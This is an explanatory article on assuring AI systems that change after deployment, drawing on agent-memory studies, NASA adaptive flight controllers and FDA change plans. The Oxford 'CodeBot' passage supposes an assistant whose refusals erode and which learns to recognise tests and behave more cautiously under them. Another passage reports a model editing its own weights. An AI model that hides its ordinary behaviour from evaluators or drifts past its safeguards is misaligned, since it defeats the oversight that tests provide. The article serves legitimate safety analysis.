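# Assurance of AI systems that keep learning after deployment

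## What changes after deployment, and what a safety assessment covers

Assurance means gathering evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use and presenting it so that others can check it. For AI systems, most of this evidence comes from tests. Testers ask a language model for help with malware and count how often it refuses, or they run a diagnostic program on scans whose diagnoses doctors already know. Nearly all such tests cover one version of the system, and anyone who relies on the results assumes that users will get the same version.

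Some AI systems change after they are tested. A model may go on adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine how a neural network responds to an input. The software around a model may save notes about earlier conversations and feed them into later ones. These systems are adaptive, meaning that use or new data can update them and change their behaviour after deployment. The EU's AI Act allows for this in its definition of an AI system. A test result from January describes the system as it was then, so someone has to work out how far it still applies in June.

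### Train, freeze, test, deploy

A developer normally trains a model on a large body of data, then stops adjusting the weights and saves them. The result is called a frozen model, or a "locked" one by regulators of medical devices. Testers examine the frozen model, and the developer releases the same file. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's essay *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (January 2026) describes how a government AI safety institute follows this protocol. The institute receives a model, runs a test suite on it and writes a report, and the model is then either released or not. The report applies to the product because the tested model and the released model are identical. When the developer wants a better model, it trains a new one and testing starts again, so each report expires on a known date, the day of the next release.

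*In-Cell Learning* (2026), a paper about updating language models after release, lists the assessments that accumulate around a released model file. These include a benchmark report, a red-team review (by testers who try to make the model misbehave), integration tests, and increasingly an external sign-off. Each applies to one exact set of weights. The paper therefore identifies "loss of certification" as the main drawback of learning in deployment, ahead of computing time. Strictly speaking, changing even one weight means that none of these assessments applies to the file anymore.

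Even with frozen models, users partly have to trust that the model stays the same. According to the Oxford essay, companies disclose little about how often they update the models behind their products, and someone using a chatbot over the internet cannot compare today's weights with yesterday's. But developers make these updates in separate steps, away from users, and can test each one before release.

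### Five ways a deployed system changes

Periodic retraining is the familiar kind of change after deployment. Feuerriegel (2026), in *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing*, used Bosch maintenance data covering 25 product configurations over five years. A prediction model in this setting has to learn from each new configuration and keep working for the older ones, which are still running. The machines produce too much sensor data for repeated retraining on the full history to be practical. Continual learning instead updates a model repeatedly on new data without training it from scratch. In Feuerriegel's experiments, it lowered cost-related indicators by more than 40% relative to the alternatives, including plain fine-tuning and a separate model for each configuration. Such a model doesn't change between updates, so testers can still assess a fixed version.

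Online weight updates involve no such pause. *CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system that sits behind an ordinary chat interface. It stores the agent's attempts at tasks in a buffer and reuses them to train the weights in the background during deployment. On an adversarial task, this training led to better transfer to later tasks and less forgetting than leaving the experience in the prompt.

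With stored memory, the software saves text about the user or past tasks and adds it to later prompts, without changing the model's weights. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026), which announces a frontier model released in October, advertises an "Active Memory" that keeps track of what matters to the user. Open-source agent frameworks also store memory, and their methods are open to inspection. OpenClaw keeps its memory as text files in the user's workspace, and Hermes-Agent has a background process that rewrites entries in a user profile. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested both frameworks.

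The same two frameworks can also acquire new tools by writing "skills", reusable procedures that the agent saves from one chat and applies in another. A workflow, meaning the order of steps and how work is divided among several model calls, can change too. AFlow, a research framework, searches over workflows written as code and uses the results of running them to guide the search.

Self-modification is the newest and least established of the five. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (November 2026) described an experiment in which an open model with 27 billion weights received its own weights as data and edited some of them, with the usual training tools switched off. The best edit raised its accuracy on unseen maths problems by 6.6 percentage points. The newspaper found no independent replication.

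### A notation for the whole system

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, give a compact way to write all of this. An agent has four parts that can change:

θ = (M, mem, T, W)

where M is the language model, mem its memory, T its tools and W its workflow. When the agent works on a task it leaves a record τ, the sequence of situations and actions. It also gets feedback r, either from the environment or from its own critique of the result. An update function f then produces the next state:

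θ′ = f(θ, τ, r)

Over a series of tasks, the state moves from θ₀ to θ₁ = f(θ₀, τ₀, r₀), then to θ₂ = f(θ₁, τ₁, r₁), and so on. Retraining and online updates both change M, but they differ in how often f runs and whether users are present when it runs. A memory feature changes mem. Because the old state θ is an input to f, the system's present state partly determines how it will change next. For example, when an agent writes its own notes, the current model determines what goes into them.

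Freezing the weights guarantees only that M′ = M. Suppose that testers examined θ₀ = (M, mem₀, T₀, W₀), perhaps with an empty memory. After n tasks, the user meets θₙ = (M, memₙ, Tₙ, Wₙ). The model is identical, but the behaviour can differ because the agent acts on all four parts together. Mao and colleagues describe a user who insists in one chat that throwing belongings away is never right and asks for a keep-everything method, which the agent records in its profile of the user. In a new chat, the user asks for a decluttering guide for a client and does not mention the method. In the guide, the agent still tells the client to catalogue every item.

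Having a memory does not by itself make a system adaptive. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) compares two designs. In the paper's tests, Agent Workflow Memory creates all its workflows beforehand from a fixed set of examples and does not change them in use, so testers can treat the library as one more component to test. ReasoningBank writes new entries throughout deployment, so its behaviour changes "even though the underlying language model remains fixed". To support an assessment, a snapshot has to include all four parts of θ and state which of them f may still change.

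The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2 October 2026) breaks f into smaller steps. One mechanism proposes candidate updates from the record and the feedback. A selection rule then picks one of them, or none, using an estimate of its usefulness and a separate condition for whether the system has authority to make the change. The last step commits, revises, ignores or quarantines the update. This version is more cumbersome, but it gives an assessor places to put a check. It also separates whether an update worked on one task from whether the system ought to reuse it on others, which a single feedback score r tends to merge.

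### The Oxford argument

The Oxford essay is about changes to M. Its example is CodeBot, an imaginary coding assistant whose weights update whenever users accept, reject or correct a suggestion. Before release, CodeBot refuses to write malware, gives only limited help with known vulnerabilities, writes secure code by default and passes its tests. The essay then describes three things that could happen over the next six months.

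Security researchers discuss vulnerabilities with CodeBot for legitimate reasons. CodeBot learns partly from these conversations and gets better at exploiting software flaws, so the earlier measurement of its capabilities is no longer accurate. Other users object when CodeBot refuses their requests, and many of them are professionals with a good reason to ask. If updates follow user satisfaction, CodeBot learns that people who object are usually right, and it refuses less and less even though no one has attacked it. CodeBot may also learn to recognise the formal, systematic questioning typical of tests and respond more cautiously to it, so that test results no longer show how it behaves in ordinary use.

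These are thought experiments and the essay reports no measurements, though Shao and colleagues had by then found losses of safety in several kinds of learning agent. The three are not equally plausible. Erosion of refusals follows almost directly from the training signal. Recognition of tests is harder to explain, because training on accepted and rejected suggestions doesn't reward caution in front of testers. It could arise if refusals eroded only in the casual conversations where the model learned the change, while its answers to formal test prompts stayed the same. It could also arise if the testers' sessions entered the training data. The essay raises this second possibility as an objection to the remedy of constant testing, because a model that learns from its tests may learn to pass them.

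Another mechanism, catastrophic forgetting, does not require any particular pattern in users' behaviour. It is the loss of earlier abilities when a neural network trains on something new. Researchers first saw it in very small networks more than 35 years ago, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, and it still occurs in large language models. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Models*, state the problem formally. Tasks 1 to T arrive one after another, each with its own data, and the aim is to find a single set of weights that keeps the sum of the losses L₁ + L₂ + … + L_T low. But a trainer who has only the data for task t can train only to lower Lₜ, and the same step can also raise the loss on an earlier task, such as L₁.

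Their survey sorts the traditional remedies for forgetting into three families. Rehearsal mixes stored or regenerated examples of old tasks into the new data, which takes storage and sometimes compromises privacy. Regularisation penalises changes to the weights that mattered most for old tasks. Architectural methods freeze the old weights and add new ones for each task, which protects old skills well but reduces how much learning one task helps with the next.

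These methods all protect only what the trainer has counted as an old task. The Oxford essay points out that a model's learned tendency to refuse harmful requests is stored in the same weights as everything else, with nothing separating it. If nobody includes refusals among the behaviors to preserve, a method can score well on measures of forgetting even though the model has lost them.

According to the essay, documentation would also go out of date, because it would describe a model that no longer exists. Version numbers would lose their meaning, since there is no natural point at which a million conversations add up to a new version. After an accident, investigators would have to separate the effect of the original training from the effect of what came later. The essay suggests several possible responses, including limiting how far a model may move from its tested state before it must be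 tested again, logging what the model has learned, and separating the parts that hold safety behaviour from the parts that learn. It says that none of its proposals is fully developed.

### Does deleting a memory undo it?

The essay treats stored memory differently because someone can delete a harmful document that a model looks up, whereas nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from the weights. That is right for a file that a user uploaded and the model only reads, but most agent memory does not consist of such files.

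Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026), in *Forget the Lineage*, had a language model manage the memory for a standard set of long conversations. The model wrote 967 further memories from 2,795 turns of dialogue, such as summaries and extracted facts, and later entries drew on earlier ones. Deleting a user's message does not delete the memories derived from it. Commercial products have a simpler version of the problem. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026) reports that removing a saved memory in ChatGPT does not guarantee that the information disappears from the chat history, and that in Microsoft's Copilot the information stays in the corresponding chat session.

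*AfterDeleteBench* (Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an agent would reveal a secret from material left behind after the original record was deleted. The test gave an agent a made-up secret, let the system build a summary, deleted the original record and asked for the secret in one direct question. A small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, revealed it in about two thirds of cases, while a matched agent that had never received the secret never produced it. The summary was a verbatim copy of the records, and the deletion left it in place by design. The result therefore measures how readily a model reveals what is left, and is little evidence of how often real products leave something behind.

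Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *MEMOREPAIR*, come closer to measuring that second quantity. They tested six existing memory systems on cases in which a source had been deleted, corrected or made obsolete by an interface change. Between 69.8% and 94.3% of the affected items remained in use.

Both groups got the figure down to zero by withdrawing everything derived from the source. Both also assumed a complete record of what came from what, which nearly guarantees that result. Ameur and colleagues build their record with a blunt rule that counts everything the model had in front of it when it wrote a memory as a parent of that memory. The rule is safe but can discard many memories. If a memory has f source turns and users delete a random fraction p of all turns, the memory survives with probability of about (1 − p)^f. For p = 1%, the loss is about 4% when f = 4 and 63% when f = 100. In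 their experiments, deleting 1% of turns removed 73.0% of derived memories when the model summarised whole sessions and 3.8% when it worked from four turns at a time. The system can write the lost memories again from what survives, but this takes further model calls.

They also found that after an ordinary deletion, an attacker with all the files and current keys recovered 70 of 71 "forgotten" secrets from the disk. This is a serious privacy problem, but it matters less for whether the agent will act on the deleted material, unless something loads it again.

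Correcting a memory has similar limits. Mao and colleagues found that follow-up answers relied on a user's dubious claim in 68.1% of runs where the agent had saved the claim, against 35.6% where it had not. The agents chose what to save, so some of that gap may reflect differences between the claims rather than the effect of saving them. In a trial of Hermes-Agent with one model, editing the stored note lowered failures only from 36.3% to 30.3%. But that model saves the claim in fewer than a quarter of its runs, so many of the remaining failures probably did not involve a saved note. A strong instruction not to save reduced failures to the level of runs that saved nothing.

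A weaker form of the Oxford claim holds. Memory is easier to repair than weights because it consists of separate items that a system can list, trace and rebuild, provided that somebody kept records from the start. Chen, Feng and colleagues note that there is little evidence on repairing descendants or on what happens once the agent resumes learning. Deleting an entry also helps only after somebody has noticed the harm, and it doesn't make the original test report describe θₙ.

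### Where things stood in late 2026

Sources from October 2026 still describe frontier models as having frozen weights. Chen, Feng and colleagues call deployed language models largely static in their survey. A partner at the law firm Trilegal makes the same observation in a column for the Indian business newspaper Mint, and concludes that all safety evaluation happens before release. These are general statements by outsiders, and the companies disclose too little to confirm that they hold for every product.

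Companies now sell learning from use as a service, mostly for narrower or open models. Inc. Russia describes Trajectory, an 18-employee start-up whose platform collects data on how an open model performs in a customer's application and automatically retrains the model on that data. Its customers include Nvidia and the legal AI company Harvey, and its founders stress that people stay in control of the training. Snowflake's *Cortex Training* announces the public preview of a similar service, which lets customers feed logged agent activity back into training. Automation World's *Deep Learning Software Upgrade* (June 2026) reports a continual-learning feature in MVTec's industrial vision software. The code editor Cursor is closer to the frontier than any of these, and trains frequent updates to its coding model on user feedback.

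Experts disagree about how soon frontier models will learn continually. Transformer reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel called the lack of continual learning a major bottleneck in mid-2025 and did not expect a solution within the next few years. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now heads Safe Superintelligence, agreed with him. A March 2026 paper by Emmanuel Dupoux, Yann LeCun and Jitendra Malik, summarised in The Indian Express' *Why AI systems don't learn on their own*, went further. It calls for a new design in which a separate controller decides what to learn from and when. The Oxford essay also describes continual learning at the frontier as fairly far off.

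Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, however, said in August 2025 that his company had some evidence that continual learning is an easier problem than it seems. His colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. The Mint columnist expects models that keep learning after deployment soon and guesses that companies are delaying mainly because of safety concerns, but catastrophic forgetting would explain the delay equally well.

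If the October descriptions are accurate, Douglas's forecast had little time left to come true, though "satisfying" is vague. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, thinks scaling up existing systems will produce something indistinguishable from human learning anyway. The disagreement matters less for assurance than it might seem, because if Lambert is right, much of the adaptation could happen in context and memory while M stays frozen, and the system in use would still come to differ from the one tested.

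### Four things an assessor can hold fixed

When an assessor cannot hold the whole system fixed, the assessment can rely on something else that stays fixed. One option is to fix each version, so that the system changes only in separate releases and every release is assessed before users get it. Another is to fix the range of change, so that the system may adapt freely, but only in named components or within limits the assessor has approved beforehand. The assessor can also fix the learning procedure and examine the data source, objective, update rule and tests that together turn one version into the next. Finally, the assessor can fully assess a baseline version and keep measuring how far the current system has drifted from it.

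## Flight controls that learn in the air

Engineers dealt with systems that change in use long before language models existed. How an aircraft responds to its controls depends on its speed, altitude and any damage, so a controller tuned for one condition can perform badly in another. An adaptive flight controller adjusts its own settings during flight. NASA flew one on the X-15 rocket plane in the 1960s and another, built around a neural network, on a modified F-15 in 2006. Both were cases of bounded adaptation, since the engineers let only a few numbers change.

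### The X-15 accident of November 1967

A B-52 bomber carried the X-15 to about 45,000 feet and released it. The rocket plane could then climb above 350,000 feet, where the air is so thin that the tail surfaces have almost no effect. Minutes later it re-entered thicker air, where they had a strong effect. The controller's gain, or how far it moves a surface in response to a given unwanted rotation, therefore has to change during the flight. If the gain is too low, the aircraft keeps wobbling, and if it is too high, the controller overcorrects and causes a new oscillation.

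Two of the three X-15s had gains that the pilot selected. The third carried the MH-96, a Honeywell system that set the gains in pitch, roll and yaw automatically. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) describes the method. The system raised each gain until the controls began to oscillate slightly, at the verge of instability, and then kept the oscillation below a preset size. Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, a 2008 reconstruction, write the test as

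y = |filtered control signal| − threshold

where the filter passes only the frequencies at which instability would first appear. A positive y lowers the gain and a negative y raises it. The designers needed no accurate model of the aerodynamics, and the system needed no measurement of airspeed.

The adaptive system performed well on most of its 65 flights. Pilots preferred it to the fixed-gain system during re-entry and other phases in thin air, and rated the two about equally elsewhere. But the gain often strayed from its ideal value. During re-entry, slack in the mechanical controls delayed the drop in gain, so it stayed at its maximum while the tail surfaces were becoming effective again. Electrical noise, turbulence and brisk stick movements pushed the gain too low.

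Saturation was more dangerous. A large command could drive the electronics to their limit, which masked the small, fast oscillation that the gain changer relied on. When the gain changer detected no oscillation, it raised the gain further. The control loop then became unstable, and the oscillation grew until the surfaces were moving as fast as they could, and then sustained itself. On two flights the X-15 briefly became uncontrollable in roll, because pitch and roll shared the same tail surfaces and pitch was using all the available movement.

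On 15 November 1967, one minute after launch, arcing in an experiment's motor disturbed the aircraft's electrical system for almost three minutes. *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, by Barshi, Statler and Orr, gives a timeline. The pilot, Major Michael Adams, reported malfunction lights and then the loss of his pitch and roll dampers, while ground control kept telling him that the flight looked good. The aircraft drifted off its heading. Near the top of the climb, Adams switched to direct control of the small thrusters, and a minute later he reported a spin. He came out of it after three revolutions, in an inverted dive. Seven seconds later, the MH-96 began to oscillate, swinging the tail surfaces back and forth at their maximum rate of 26 degrees per second. The aircraft began to break up 17 seconds later, and Adams died.

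Barshi and colleagues say that the electrical disturbance precipitated the accident. They blame managers for not requiring environmental tests of the experiment, and the aircraft's design and ground control for failing to alert Adams. They list the MH-96's known tendency to oscillate near maximum gain as a contributing factor rather than the cause, yet they also conclude that loads from this oscillation destroyed the aircraft. In NASA's slightly different 1971 account, the saturated controls could no longer damp the motions left over from the spin, which then exceeded the structural limits. In both accounts, Adams had survived the spin, but the self-adjusting gains removed his chance to recover from the dive.

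Adams was supposed to disengage the MH-96 when he changed to the other stick, and the evidence indicates that he forgot. Disengaging it would probably have prevented the oscillation, but this safeguard depended on a pilot under extreme workload remembering to do it. According to Popular Science's *In a Fight Between a Pilot and his Aircraft*, the official accident board made recommendations about people and displays, including a heading indicator in the control room and medical screening for vertigo. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) calls the accident the only fatal one to the crew of an aerospace vehicle with an adaptive flight control system.

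Dydek and colleagues simulated the flight and found that a modern adaptive controller would have recovered the aircraft. They also claim that all of the roughly 200 X-15 flights would have been safe with such a controller, which is far more than the simulation supports. They represented the electrical fault as an 80% loss of effectiveness in one tail surface, reconstructed events largely from radio transcripts, and couldn't reproduce the pilot's recovery from the spin. The simulation is better evidence that the X-15's MH-96 controller had a weakness that later designs address.

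### What the F-15's network could change

NASA's Intelligent Flight Control System was meant to keep a damaged aircraft flyable. *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project* (Bosworth and Williams-Hayes, 2007) describes a conventional controller with a small learning component added. The conventional part contained a simplified model of the aircraft and a reference model, which specified how an ideal aircraft would respond to the stick. The learning part compared the actual response with the reference and added corrections to the pitch, roll and yaw commands, without trying to diagnose what had broken.

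The network was tiny by current standards. It had seven adjustable weights for pitch, six for roll and ten for yaw, and its output was a sum of inputs multiplied by those weights. Changing a weight was equivalent to changing one of the controller's gains, or to adding a new connection, for example from a roll command to the pitch controls. Every 0.0125 seconds each weight changed by

ΔW = −G · (error × input + damping) · dt

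where G sets the speed of learning and the damping term grows with the error and with the weight.

To limit the learning, the engineers capped the size of each weight, which restricted how much the network could do in early flights. They also applied dead zones, which kept the network from adapting to errors below a threshold. They set the thresholds at 120% of the errors they observed while flying moderately aggressive manoeuvres in a simulator. The network ran on a single research processor with no redundancy, while the limits and safety monitors ran on the flight-critical computers. A project summary by Bosworth reports that only very aggressive pilot inputs triggered safety disengagements, and that turbulence and sensor noise did not harm the learning.

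### What happened when the tail surface froze

The stabilators, the movable horizontal tail surfaces, provide most of the F-15's control in pitch and roll. The software simulated a failure by holding the left one still, either at its normal position or offset by 2 or 4 degrees. A pull on the stick then produced half the expected pitching force and a strong roll. The team also simulated a loss of stability, but the aircraft was more stable than the aerodynamic model predicted, so this test was milder than planned.

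Two test pilots flew in formation with another aircraft and rated the handling on the Cooper-Harper scale, which runs from 1 (best) to 10. Ratings below 4 count as Level 1, the best class. The healthy aircraft got 2 from both pilots for fine tracking. With the frozen stabilator the ratings for the same task were:

| Stabilator position | Pilot | Without adaptation | With adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
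| Normal | A | 5, then 3 on a later date | 3 |
| Normal | B | 4 | 4 in pitch, 7 in roll |
| 2° offset | A | 3 | 2 |
| 2° offset | B | 3 | 4 in pitch, 7 in roll |
| 4° offset | A | 3 | 3 |
| 4° offset | B | 3 | 4 in pitch, 4 in roll |

The project aimed to show an improvement of one full handling level, but these ratings do not show it. One reason is that the pilots adapted too. Pilot A found the failed aircraft alarming at first, but on his second attempt he rated it almost as good as a healthy one, so the network had little left to improve. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes think the pilots were unconsciously moving the stick diagonally to cancel the unwanted roll. This also changed the data the network was learning from.

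Adaptation helped in pitch. For Pilot A with the 2-degree offset, the aircraft became more responsive, and unwanted roll from pitch commands fell by about 30%. But Pilot B twice got into a pilot-induced oscillation in roll, in which the pilot's corrections are out of step with the aircraft and reinforce the motion they are meant to stop.

To find out why, the engineers took the weights from the end of each flight, held them constant in a simple model of the aircraft, and changed them one at a time. A pitch weight called WQ4 was mostly responsible. Its learned value fed roll information into the pitch controls, which reduced the unwanted pitching when the pilot rolled but distorted the roll response. Setting WQ4 to zero made the roll look normal again, but the unwanted pitching returned. Raising a roll weight, WP1, to its limit also restored the roll response, with no apparent drawback.

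The dead zone kept the network from raising WP1. Formation flying is mainly a pitch task, and even during the oscillation the roll errors stayed below the threshold for learning. The dead zone was a safeguard against too much learning, but here it kept the network from correcting something it had learned elsewhere. A smaller dead zone would fix this case but make the system more sensitive to small errors. The cap on weights may also have hurt pitch tracking, since one pitch weight usually reached its limit in these tasks.

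With two pilots and roughly one flight per condition, the ratings are weak evidence of how often such oscillations would occur. The engineering analysis is stronger evidence, because its predictions matched the measured responses. It also found that, without adaptation, the three failures were practically indistinguishable for manoeuvres of this size. With adaptation, the aircraft behaved well for Pilot A and badly for Pilot B, despite the same network and much the same failure, so a test with only one of them would have missed the behaviour the other encountered.

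### A stability proof for one variable

Flight tests can cover only some of the states that an adaptive controller might reach, so control theorists try to prove something about all of them. The usual method works on a system with a single variable x, say a rotation rate that the controller should keep close to a reference. Suppose that

x' = ax + u

where x' is the rate of change of x, u is the control and a is a constant that nobody knows. If a is positive, x grows by itself unless the controller acts. The reference model describes the desired behaviour:

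xm' = −c·xm + r, with c > 0

Here r is the pilot's command. The controller applies u = −kx + r, so that x' = (a − k)x + r. With the ideal gain k* = a + c this becomes x' = −cx + r, exactly the reference. But since a is unknown, so is k*, and the controller has to adjust k as it goes. Let e = x − xm be the error, and let the update rule be

k' = g·e·x

with a learning speed g > 0. This has the same basic form as the F-15's rule, a gain times an error times an input.

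Subtracting the reference equation from the equation for x gives

e' = (a − k)x + c·xm

and putting xm = x − e turns this into

e' = −c·e − (k − k*)x

The proof then uses a quantity that combines the tracking error with the error in the gain:

V = e²/2 + (k − k*)²/(2g)

Its rate of change is

V' = e·e' + (k − k*)·k'/g
= −c·e² − (k − k*)·x·e + (k − k*)·e·x
= −c·e²

This update rule is chosen because it makes the two terms that contain the unknown k* cancel. V can never increase. If V starts at V₀, |e| can never exceed √(2V₀), and k can never be further than √(2gV₀) from k*. If the command is bounded, a further standard step shows that e shrinks to zero.

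The bound on the error can be large, because V₀ depends on how wrong the gain was at the start, and an error below the bound can still be large enough to break an aircraft. The proof also does not show that k settles at k*. Suppose a = 1, c = 2 and g = 1, so that k* = 3. The pilot commands nothing, the reference stays at zero, and k starts at 0. If a gust sets x to 1, the controller raises k until x has died away, and solving the equations shows that k stops at about 2.41. After a gust three times as large, k stops at about 4.16. The error vanishes in both cases, but the final gain depends on the gust. A steady non-zero command would bring k to 3, because a wrong gain would keep producing an error. Control theorists call an input that is varied enough to expose every wrong parameter "persistently exciting", and ordinary flying may not provide one.

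### How small unmodelled effects break the proof

The derivation assumes that the equation for x is complete. But in a real aircraft, the control surfaces lag slightly behind commands, the structure flexes, and small disturbances persist. In the early 1980s, Charles Rohrs and colleagues tested adaptive controllers with stability proofs of this kind on systems that included fast, well-damped dynamics a designer would normally ignore. The controllers became unstable under some rapidly varying commands, and also under small persistent disturbances, which made the gains drift slowly upward.

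The drift appears in the example if we add a constant push d = 1, such as a slightly bent surface might cause, so that x' = x + u + 1. With the pilot's command and the reference at zero, e equals x and the update rule becomes k' = x². This is never negative, so k can only rise. The rise is harmless in the ideal equation, and it is slow because x settles near 1/(k − 1), which shrinks as k grows.

With two lags of 0.1 seconds each between the command and the surface, a standard stability test shows that the gain k must stay between 1 and about 16.2. Starting from 3, k passes 16.2 after roughly 20 minutes and the system becomes unstable. Until shortly before then, tracking improves steadily, with x falling from 0.5 to below 0.07. Anyone measuring only tracking error would conclude that the controller was improving, while its stability margin was shrinking toward zero.

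The X-15's gain changer used a different rule and had no such proof, but its failure was related. Both mechanisms raise the gain in response to a signal, and both fail when something the designer didn't model alters that signal.

### Limits and a fallback controller

Dead zones and damping terms are two common fixes for drift in the gain, and the F-15 had both. A dead zone stops the drift when the disturbance is smaller than the threshold. Damping pulls the gain back toward a chosen value even when the gain is already right, so it generally leaves some tracking error. To handle saturation, the controller that Dydek and colleagues propose uses the known limits of the control surfaces to calculate how much of the error comes from a surface at its limit, and learns only from the rest.

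Another repair is to restrict k to an interval, which in the example might run from 2 to 10. The update rule stays the same, except that it cannot push k past either end. If k* is inside the interval, the original proof still holds, because blocking such a step never moves k further from k*. The engineer can also check beforehand that every fixed gain in the interval is safe with the lags included. Stability at each fixed value does not guarantee stability while k is changing quickly, so the learning speed needs a limit too. The meaning of an interval is clear for a single gain, but hardly clear for bounds on each of a large neural network's weights. Restricting k also prevents the controller from adapting to damage so severe that k* lies outside the interval.

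Engineers can also leave the learning controller largely unrestricted and put a simple, verified controller beside it, an arrangement called a Simplex architecture. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes this as the bottom layer of a scheme for vehicles and robots that use large AI models. The learning controller normally operates the vehicle under a runtime monitor. When the monitor detects unsafe behaviour or a violated constraint, a switch transfers control to the verified controller.

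The monitor has to act while recovery is still possible. Suppose again that a = 1, and that the control can never exceed 5 in either direction. Once x is above 5, x' = x + u is positive whatever the controller does, so x keeps growing. The monitor must therefore switch before x reaches 5. If the switch takes 0.2 seconds, and the learning controller pushes at full strength in the wrong direction during that time, the monitor must act by the time x reaches about 3.2. A lower threshold gives more protection but interrupts the learning controller more often when nothing is wrong.

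This reduces what an assessor has to prove, because the evidence needs to cover only the monitor, the switch and the fallback, however the learning controller has changed. It would also have removed the X-15's dependence on the pilot's memory, provided the monitor did not rely on the same saturated signal as the gain changer. The main difficulty is that adaptive control is most useful on a damaged aircraft, but engineers may have verified the fallback only for a healthy one. This mattered little on the F-15, because its conventional controller could still fly the aircraft with a frozen stabilator. If the conventional controller could not handle the damage, the system would switch to a controller whose guarantee no longer applied.

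### Certifying adaptation as it happens

A newer approach lets the vehicle keep learning but makes the safety rule depend on how accurate the learned model currently is. *Neural Barriers* (Pan, Catellani and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a 38-gram, four-rotor drone flying a figure of eight between two obstacles in a wind of 7.6 metres per second. The engineers supplied an ordinary model of the drone, and a neural network with no earlier training learned the forces that model left out, such as the wind, during the flight.

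The method also compares the network's recent predictions with what happened and computes a bound D on the network's error. The bound should hold with probability at least 1 − α, where α is a small number the designer chooses. This technique, conformal prediction, normally assumes that the order of the data doesn't matter. Wind that changes over time violates that assumption, so the method gives recent errors more weight, which reduces the problem but may not eliminate it.

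A safety controller then makes the smallest change to the intended command that keeps the drone safe for every force within the bound. In one dimension, suppose that x must stay below a limit L and that x' = ax + u + d, where the network estimates the unknown force d as d̂. The safety rule allows x to approach the limit only at a speed proportional to the remaining distance, γ(L − x), where the designer chooses γ. The command must then satisfy

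u ≤ γ(L − x) − ax − d̂ − D

Each unit of uncertainty reduces the permitted command by one unit. When the network's predictions are poor, D is large and the drone keeps well away from obstacles. As the predictions improve, it can fly closer. The controller solves its version of this problem 100 times a second, using a bound refreshed 10 times a second and a network updated twice a second. Slow learning therefore does not delay the safety calculation.

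The guarantee assumes that the dynamics and the trajectory change smoothly, which may not hold if a part suddenly breaks. The conformal bound also applies only to a single new prediction. If α were 1% and each refreshed bound failed that often, there would be a failure about every ten seconds. Most such failures would be harmless, since an underestimated force causes a collision only when it pushes toward a nearby obstacle. But a 99% bound on a prediction does not imply a 99% chance of a safe flight, and even that chance would be far too low for an airliner. The result shows that online learning and a calculated safety margin can run together on very small hardware.

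### Learned and learning systems in civil certification

Civil aviation authorities have started with models that stop learning before approval. The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance separates "learned" AI, which is frozen, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in operation. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 guidance on machine learning covers models trained offline and frozen at approval. In November 2025, the agency opened a consultation on more detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. The standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE also limited the first issue of their joint standard for machine learning in aircraft, ARP6983/ED-324, to offline training.

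An aviation authority approves a design, and every aircraft of that type has to conform to it. A fixed learned model fits this system because the whole fleet carries identical copies. If aircraft learned in flight, each would gradually acquire its own design, much as the F-15's learned weights differed between two pilots. The authority would then need evidence throughout each aircraft's operation, and it would have to decide who may approve a change that occurs in the air. Zheng and colleagues still list certification over a system's whole life as an open research problem.

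Manufacturers can still use operational experience to improve a model by recording flight data, retraining the model on the ground and submitting the result as a new version. This delays each improvement, which is acceptable for a system that recognises runways, for example. The delay is too long for what NASA built the F-15's network to do, because a pilot whose stabilator has just jammed needs the controller to adapt within seconds.

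## The FDA's pre-approved change plans for medical AI

Civil aviation regulators treat a retrained model as a new version that needs its own approval. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices and much medical software, applies the same rule but now allows an exception. When a manufacturer applies to sell an AI device, it can also describe changes it expects to make later and the tests each change must pass. If the FDA authorises this predetermined change control plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again.

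### Why a learning device would need repeated approval

According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), the FDA evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same in use. Most AI devices reach the US market through the 510(k) route, in which the manufacturer shows that a moderate-risk device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. High-risk devices need premarket approval, which requires clinical evidence. A third route, De Novo, is for new kinds of device with low or moderate risk.

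A 510(k) device needs a new submission if a change could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness, or if its intended use changes in a major way. For devices with full approval, nearly any change that affects safety or effectiveness requires a supplement. Manufacturers retrain diagnostic models to make them more effective, so even an improvement can trigger these rules. A model retrained every month might need twelve submissions a year, and one that learned from every patient could not operate under this system.

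Manufacturers can avoid reassessment by never updating the model. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, a paper about the EU's similar rules, describes this as a common response there to the cost of reassessment. But a static model gradually loses accuracy as patients, clinical practice and measuring equipment change.

### From the 2019 proposal to the current guidance

In April 2019, the FDA published a discussion paper that distinguished between locked algorithms, which always give the same output for the same input, and adaptive ones, which change through a defined learning process. Many cases fall between the two. For example, a model that its manufacturer retrains once a year is locked between releases, and the FDA's later guidance describes such a device as "primarily 'locked'".

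The 2019 paper proposed that manufacturers specify in advance what they would change and how. *Global Regulatory Frameworks for the Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* adds that developers would be responsible for real-world performance and would keep the FDA informed of any changes in it. A new intended use would restart the approval process.

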